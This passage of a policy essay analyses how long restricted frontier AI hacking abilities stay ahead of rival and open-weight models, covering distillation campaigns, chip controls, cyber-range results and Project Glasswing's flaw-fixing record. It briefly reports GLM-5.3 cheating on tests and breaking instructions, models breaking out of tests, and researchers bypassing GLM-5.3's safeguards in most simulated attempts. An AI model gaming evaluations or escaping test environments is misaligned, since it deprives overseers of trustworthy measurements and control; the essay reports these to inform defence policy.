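Other omissions would make the wait longer. The sum assumes that better methods help everyone equally, but some help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that for very small training runs, the modern methods it tested were only about 8 times as efficient as an older design. Epoch AI reports that extrapolating these results to the largest runs, far beyond the experiments, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If the pattern is real, a university group with a few chips will fall much further behind than the sum suggests. A follower with a tenth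 of a leading developer's compute would be affected much less.

These estimates all measure general ability. Dangerous abilities may spread faster. They may also spread more slowly, especially if the follower has not trained for them or lacks rare data. A model could match last year's leader on general tests and still be worse at building exploits, as Opus 5 was compared with Mythos 5.

### Independent discovery and staff who move

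A developer with as much compute as the leader doesn't have to wait for efficiency to improve. By late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, or around four months of progress. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards.

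A leader can do little to stop rivals from making the same discoveries, but it can keep its own methods secret, and developers increasingly do. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think improvements in efficiency now spread mainly through employees who change companies. A developer can limit how many people know a method, but employees who leave will still know it. Such moves matter more for the relative lead than for any single ability, because good training methods help a rival with every later model.

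Governments could slow independent discovery by restricting who may train the largest models, as in MacAskill's proposal for an international monopoly. Without such a restriction, companies with similar resources will probably keep reaching similar abilities within months of each other.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can shorten a lead considerably. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If better methods alone cut the compute needed tenfold each year, they would take about 18 months to achieve the same reduction.

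Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described campaigns in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. By September, Anthropic was accusing at least seven, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts for five of them.

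| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Zhipu | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

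These figures suggest rapid growth, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting the campaigns. They don't show how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, so some of the exchanges weren't made for training, at least at first.

A follower can start distilling a model almost as soon as the leader releases it, though the follower still has to train on the model's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

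Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some official evidence is also careless. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1, which the advisory itself dates to early 2025.

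How long a restricted tier stays ahead depends partly on whether distillation copies the dangerous abilities too. A public model that refuses to write exploits gives a distiller no exploits to learn from, so its safeguards offer some protection. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract hacking abilities from Fable, found its defences harder to overcome and moved on to the older Opus 4.6. But distillers can collect ordinary programming answers, and skill at finding flaws comes largely from general programming ability. The American agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

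Developers can slow distillation by detecting unusual patterns of use and closing accounts. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays Anthropic's claim that new defences reduced the data collected by 90% to 99%. It also describes a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No published evidence confirms this, but such a switch would be expected if only one of several comparable models became harder to copy. Developers therefore have to share information about distillation campaigns, which the American agencies also recommend.

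The agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful. For honest customers, this would have the same drawback as Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research.

Governments can add penalties. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. Without China's cooperation, sanctions might deter companies that need foreign customers or suppliers, but they can't recover answers that a company has already collected.

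### A competitor's decision to publish

A rival that develops the same dangerous capability may use safeguards too, so its success doesn't by itself give the public access. How long the public waits therefore depends on when a developer with that capability is first willing to publish its model's weights.

Meta chose to publish Llama 2 in July 2023. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model lets others skip the cost of training it. An individual who can run the model then has access as soon as it downloads, instead of waiting years for the access effect to bring it within reach.

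Only the developer that holds a model's weights, or a government with authority over that developer, can keep them from being published. Anthropic can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model, and the American government can only make it harder for Moonshot to train one.

### What chip controls add

Restrictions on chip exports are meant to lengthen the follower's wait by reducing its compute. In the calculation, halving a follower's compute adds about 8 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, between 3 and 4 months if it improves tenfold, and 2 months if it improves 60-fold. The same restriction adds much less time if the high estimates are correct. A single reduction adds only a fixed number of months, so to keep extending the wait for each new ability, governments have to prevent the follower's compute from growing.

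Chip controls may also slow a follower's own discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances in methods needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. A follower with few chips might then have to wait for the leader's methods to leak.

Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because collecting answers and training on them at scale requires advanced chips. The company gains commercially if its rivals have fewer chips, but the argument is sound, though incomplete. Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs without eliminating it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Distillation therefore partly offsets the controls, even as they restrict it. The American government announced further restrictions on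 China's access to advanced chips on 16 November.

Falling compute requirements also make controls harder to enforce over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute to detect the training of models at a given level of capability. An ability that needs a huge data centre this year may need only a small one in two years. Controls are therefore better at preserving a relative lead, which depends on the largest training runs, than at keeping any one ability scarce. They do almost nothing once someone has published a capable model, because running it takes far less compute than training it.

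### What weight security adds

Theft can end a fixed-capability lead immediately, because the thief doesn't have to train a model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

Security specialists grade protection by the kind of attacker it can withstand, from amateurs through organised criminals and disloyal employees to the most capable states. A developer that could stop criminals but not states would still keep a restricted ability from most of the people it worries about, unless a state stole the weights and passed them on. Reaching the highest grade is expensive and slows the developer's work. Governments can provide intelligence about attackers, but the developer has to protect its own computers.

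Even perfect security cannot extend a lead past the point when others gain the same capability without stealing it. If a rival can train an equivalent model in eight months and publishes it, protecting the original weights delays public access by at most eight months. Security therefore matters most for the newest models and matters less as others catch up. Training methods need protection for longer, because a thief who learned them could use them again for the next model.

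## How long have leads lasted so far?

In hacking, the leads measured since April 2026 have been short. Rival companies have come close to the best restricted models within weeks or months, and open-weight models have trailed them by about four to seven months. One of Anthropic's ordinary models has overtaken a restricted one.

### Between rival developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated attack is easier than most real ones because the designers planted a way in, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts.

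In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer version then succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no other model had completed.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Going by release dates, it seemed to be only two weeks behind Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI found that some people who called the models equal were using results from the early version of Mythos Preview, whereas Project Glasswing members had the stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, so those tests could no longer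 separate them. On harder tests, the stronger version was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

That lead didn't last long either. By 23 June, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable, and it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). This was 11 weeks after Glasswing members got Mythos Preview.

A rival can also make up for a weaker model by running it longer. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview unusually precise at spotting flaws, but The Decoder reports that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. For an attacker with a fixed budget, the lead may therefore have been smaller than the scores suggest.

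OpenAI may have a longer lead now. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) described a better protected network with no planted way in. The models started without login details and had to take control of the research systems. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

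The network still had no human or AI team responding to attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test shows that OpenAI is well ahead of its earlier model, but not whether it is ahead of Anthropic, because AISI has not yet reported results for other companies' models.

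### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Rivals might need longer than usual to match Mythos Preview if it was far above the existing trend. To measure its lead over the trend, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

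In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than the faster trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test how well a model builds exploits. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in public catalogues was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic subsidised Glasswing members' use of Mythos Preview, so some of the increase probably came from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models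 were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

Restricting Mythos Preview therefore denied the public a substantial advantage in building exploits, but perhaps only a small one in finding flaws. Its position above the trend was also a poor guide to how long the lead would last. A rival on the old trend would have needed about seven months to catch up, but OpenAI's models were also improving faster than that trend.

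### Between Anthropic's restricted and ordinary models

In June, Anthropic's restricted models were far ahead of its ordinary ones. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage hacking operations, Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for the restricted Mythos 5 and 29.2% for the restricted Mythos Preview, compared with 16.6% for the ordinary Opus 4.8.

By September, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off had taken the lead. It scored about six points more than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only three weeks earlier. Mythos 5.2 took the lead back in November. A six-point difference could be chance, because it amounts to only three attempts in 50. But Anthropic reports the same order on CVE Rediscovery, another hacking test, where Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, Opus 5.5 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 89.6%. The three models also came in this order on the protein design test.

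Mythos 5.1 was ahead of Anthropic's ordinary models for about three weeks. Mythos Preview kept its lead longer, but Opus 5.5 passed it within six months, assuming the June and September scores are comparable.

For about two months, between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's model with the highest measured hacking ability was Opus 5.5, which anyone could use. Anthropic released it with safeguards meant to limit public use of that ability. If Anthropic had treated only Mythos as dangerous and released Opus without hacking safeguards, the public would have had a better hacking tool than the restricted model.

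A contract or law that restricted models by name could go out of date just as quickly. It would work better to restrict an ability and require developers to test every new model for it with the safeguards off. The test might have to cover several skills, because in July Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them.

### Between closed and open-weight models

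The time until an open-weight model catches up matters most for restricting access, because nobody can withdraw an ability once an open-weight model has it. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index of general ability and found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months.

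This doesn't necessarily mean the lag is growing. The average gap rose only from about 7 points to 8, and Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 for the newer figure.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag with its own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. In July, it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released in June, and found the model similar to GPT-5.2, from December, in general ability and to Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking.

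AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed comparison for hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that require an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind.

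On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI has few such ranges, so it considers this weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. From both kinds of test, AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

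The newest estimate comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's hacking index.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
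| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's forecast

AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Two models released over the summer provided the first evidence.

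Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and has since published its weights, which it had promised to do by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. An open-weight model had therefore completed the attack less than four months after Mythos Preview first did. By then, four publicly released closed models had also finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

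Kimi K3 was still much weaker than the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, while they reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never built an exploit that took full control, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

But low reliability is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10%, 20 runs would give about an 88% chance of at least one success. On a defended network, the failed attempts might expose the attacker.

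GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview at building exploits. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on the same Chrome flaws. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that the model built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

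Both rates are far below the 20 in 41 that the two government institutes recorded for the best American models in July. Either the test conditions differed or those models were better than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up with April's leading model but not with August's. But Barry's estimate suggests that it had not fully matched Mythos Preview. Counting the six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release puts its overall hacking ability at the level of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

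Still, GLM-5.3 can do real damage. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that the model could produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they note that CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

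These results allow a first check of Anthropic's 2 June forecast that many other developers would have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). On 29 September, less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had arrived.

The forecast may still prove right about "many" developers, since the published results clearly support the claim for only a few. But defenders have to be ready for the first such model without effective safeguards, which by Anthropic's own assessment came about three months after the forecast. A senior AISI official had given a more accurate estimate on 4 June, when he said that open-weight models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

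The next table gives dates for individual abilities. Each ability's start date is the month when a developer first gave it to vetted users or released a model that had it behind safeguards.

| Ability | First restricted appearance | First match by a rival | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once in 10 attempts | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
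| Building full Chrome exploits about as often as Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear, but GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key hacking tests by June 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Completing Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None reported by June 2026 | None reported |
| Scoring about 61% on CyScenarioBench | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | None reported |
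| Solving Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No results for other companies | None reported |

The CyScenarioBench match is uncertain. Anthropic says the companies' scores come from different tasks, though the test's developer had told Epoch AI in June that the scores were comparable. The empty cells don't prove a long lead, because few people have run the hardest tests on open-weight models.

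### Why the measured gaps may be wrong

A developer can make its model look closer to the leaders by training it on tasks that resemble the tests. Some models also cheat on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke the instructions in a separate evaluation.

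AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on whole attacks than on short tasks, as one would expect if open-weight models do better on tests than in practice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

Distillation could leave a model further behind in hacking than in general ability, because developers can't copy answers that safeguards block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 scores well in general but does poorly on exploits. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in hacking than in general ability.

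Published lags also leave out unreleased models. A closed developer may be using a better model internally, so the real lag between the best closed and open-weight models can be longer than the published one. This extra time doesn't help outside defenders, who can only start preparing when they get access. Release dates can also make a company's lead over a rival look longer than it was, because the rival may have matched the company's model months before releasing its own.

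AISI's method could make open-weight models look slightly further behind than they are, because AISI did not adjust its setup to maximise their performance. It also compared models at equal numbers of tokens, although their prices differ greatly. A long attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts could make up for a low success rate, but they would not help with a step the model can never complete.

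### Biology and AI research

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of how far open-weight models lag in dangerous biology or in AI research. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

The general lag of roughly three to eight months is probably a fair first guess for AI research, since so much of that work is ordinary programming. The lag could be longer for work on the largest training runs, because few people outside the leading companies get to practise it.

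The general lag is a poorer guide in biology. A language model can match another on general tests and still be less accurate on the rare facts that matter for weapons. Many biological design tools have been open from the start, so there may be no closed lead to measure for them. Anthropic's protein design test doesn't measure a lead in dangerous biology, because it tests a useful skill and compares only the company's own models. To measure one, an evaluator would have to give the same hazardous tasks to closed models with their safeguards off and to each new open-weight model.

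## Do defenders gain enough from the lead?

Open-weight models have lately been about four to seven months behind the best restricted models in hacking. That lead protects people only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit. A company that repairs its software in days could benefit from even a short lead, but one that never installs updates could gain nothing from a much longer one.

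### Preparing instead of preventing

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading. Her main reason is that any given capability gets cheaper over time, so a government that wanted to keep it from terrorists would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers.

She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. In reality, nuclear weapons still depend on enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even with this physical bottleneck, enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

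Toner would use the adaptation buffer to make attacks less harmful. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She supports briefly delaying the open release of new capabilities, because this lengthens the buffer. Good forecasts lengthen it too, since people can start preparing before the capability exists.

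Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to deny malicious users access by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. They worry that a single attack could be catastrophic. For some abilities, society may be unable to build any defence in time.

Toner concedes much of this. She accepts that infrastructure operators may be very hard to reform, and that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also pessimistic about what happens if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years. But even if preparation fails, permanent denial would be no more workable. If no defence is possible, a delay still has value because it postpones the harm, but people are no safer when it ends.

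### How many flaws did Glasswing find and fix?

Hacking offers the best test of Toner's strategy, because Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start and has published results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

Later totals are much larger, partly because they include less serious flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added about 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of the combined total had been rated serious by then.

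Anthropic got the figure of 129,000 from a survey of partners. Only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Glasswing had about 200 partners by then, so a fivefold increase is roughly what we would get if the others found flaws almost as often as those 33. But the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

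Punto Informatico also reports that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. That number is about 7% of the combined total, though one patch can repair several flaws. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because the flaws are in the partners' own systems. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it and that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

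The open-source figures are easier to examine because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the numbers from May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
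| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2% to be real. That percentage includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without outside review.

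In May, Anthropic attributed the small number of patches partly to timing. The industry normally gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Timing no longer explains the missing patches for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later. The true share could be lower, because some of those reports may have been mistaken or duplicates, and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers make without announcing them.

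The security company VulnCheck counted even fewer repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, only 15 more than in September. The ledger omits details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference from 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the repair rate look worse than it is because most of the candidates are unconfirmed.

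The main shortage is of people to check reports and write fixes. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports, and 19 of the first 34 he assessed weren't security flaws. Each mistaken report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a fix.

Companies that repair their own code work much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that Google patched 62 flaws the model had found in Chrome. Customers of Claude Security repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was already public, so some of the work defenders need to do doesn't depend on a restricted tier.

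### One flaw from report to installation

A patch protects nobody until people install it. A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that organisations use to run their internal services, shows how long the whole process can take. The flaw let an outsider run programs on the platform without logging in. The security company Searchlight Cyber reported it on 1 April. SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* reports that attackers were using the flaw days after the patch came out.

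| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Searchlight Cyber reports the flaw | 1 April | 0 |
| ServiceNow protects the systems it hosts itself | Almost at once | About 1 |
| ServiceNow releases a patch for customers who run their own systems | 13 July | 103 |
| Researchers confirm the first attack | 17 July | 107 |
| Half of those customers have installed the patch (estimate) | 8 October | 190 |

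The last row is an estimate because SC Media reports only that such customers often take weeks. It uses the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which was 87 days in a report by the credit rating company Moody's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The median for other flaws was 107 days. The data are from February, before Mythos Preview, so organisations may patch faster now.

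The estimated total is just over six months, near the end of the four to seven months it takes open-weight models to catch up. Half of the customers would still be unprotected then. The total leaves out the time needed to find the flaw and check that it is real, and Anthropic's reviewers have a long queue of unchecked candidates.

The first known attack came four days after the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new code to see what a patch repaired, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Attackers also began exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter software within five days of its patch on 29 July, and ransomware groups were using it by mid-September, according to SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns*.

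AI has made this comparison much faster. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a security researcher describes using Claude Code to turn a patch for Drupal, the website software, into a working attack in 51 minutes, with one human intervention. He estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

Defenders therefore face two deadlines. They need to repair flaws that nobody else has found before attackers get a comparable model, and they need to install each patch within days of its release. A restricted tier extends the first deadline but does little for the second, because attackers can study patches with models they already have. Each repair made through Glasswing also creates a short period of extra danger for organisations that are slow to update.

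To shorten the process, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. The shorter deadline should speed up repairs at companies with staff to spare, but if a company is short of staff, Anthropic could publish flaws before they are patched. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending large numbers of reports.

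### Who is left out

Much of the benefit to defenders depends on who installs the updates. PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, received a patch for a serious flaw on 21 October, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within five days. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 sites that had not yet shown a fixed version the day after the release. Where a hosting company managed the software, 96% of sites showed a fixed version within two days of the release. Among sites on cloud servers that owners updated themselves, 13% showed one within two days and 23% after two weeks. Some servers can receive a fix without changing their version number, so these figures may miss some repairs.

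A small firm that pays for managed hosting may therefore be better protected than a larger one that runs its own servers. Small firms are most exposed when they rely on software that nobody updates for them.

Public bodies are among the slowest to fix security flaws. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports on 1,293 customers of the security company Detectify. Public-sector customers fixed 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 37.4% for technology companies. Detectify's chief executive blames old systems, slow purchasing, too few specialists and services that cannot easily go offline. Many hospitals have the same problems. Patching in a hurry also carries risks. According to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some of the NSA's systems from restarting during an outage that lasted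 days.

Software without an active maintainer is worse off, because there may be nobody to write a patch. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and then publish the flaw when its deadline expires. Publication warns the software's users but also reveals the flaw to attackers.

Owners of equipment that can't be updated have to limit access to it, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. This helps against outsiders but not against someone already inside the network. Replacing the equipment could take years, far longer than any lead measured so far.

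Finding new flaws also doesn't fix old ones. IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* (2026) cites an analysis of criminal markets from January 2023 to January 2026, in which 70% of the exploits buyers requested were for flaws more than two years old. Patches for most of these flaws had probably existed for a long time.

In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for the use of its models, which can write and test patches, but they don't directly pay maintainers to review those patches. They also make no difference to organisations that don't install the patches.

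### Attacks since April

So far, there is little sign of the surge in attacks that many people feared. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that AI played a practical part in 8% of the threat reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked from July to September, and that people still chose the targets. A Rapid7 vice president said that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation.

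VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. Moody's noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of tests, but that no criminal or state group was publicly known to have run a comparable campaign.

Several explanations fit these findings. The restriction may have worked, or attackers may not have needed better models, because old flaws and stolen passwords were enough. It may also be too early to tell, since the first open-weight models close to Mythos Preview appeared only in July and August. Investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI to write an exploit, so 8% could be too low. One commentator said that the vCenter attack "screams" AI assistance, but he based this on the attack's speed.

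For hacking, the lead seems long enough for companies that repair their own products and update their customers automatically. It is too short for most volunteer-run projects, public bodies and organisations that install their own updates. Because these groups run so much important software, I think the lead is too short overall. It has still prevented some harm if attackers would otherwise have found the flaws in Firefox and Chrome first.

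### What the same months would buy in biology

The length of the buffer in biology is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured how far open-weight models lag in dangerous abilities. Toner thinks the buffer for one ability, helping novices create known pathogens, had already begun when she wrote. She cites a system card in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do this. If she is right, society has had more time to prepare than if the buffer had begun with the newest models. There is no such buffer for biological design tools that are already public.

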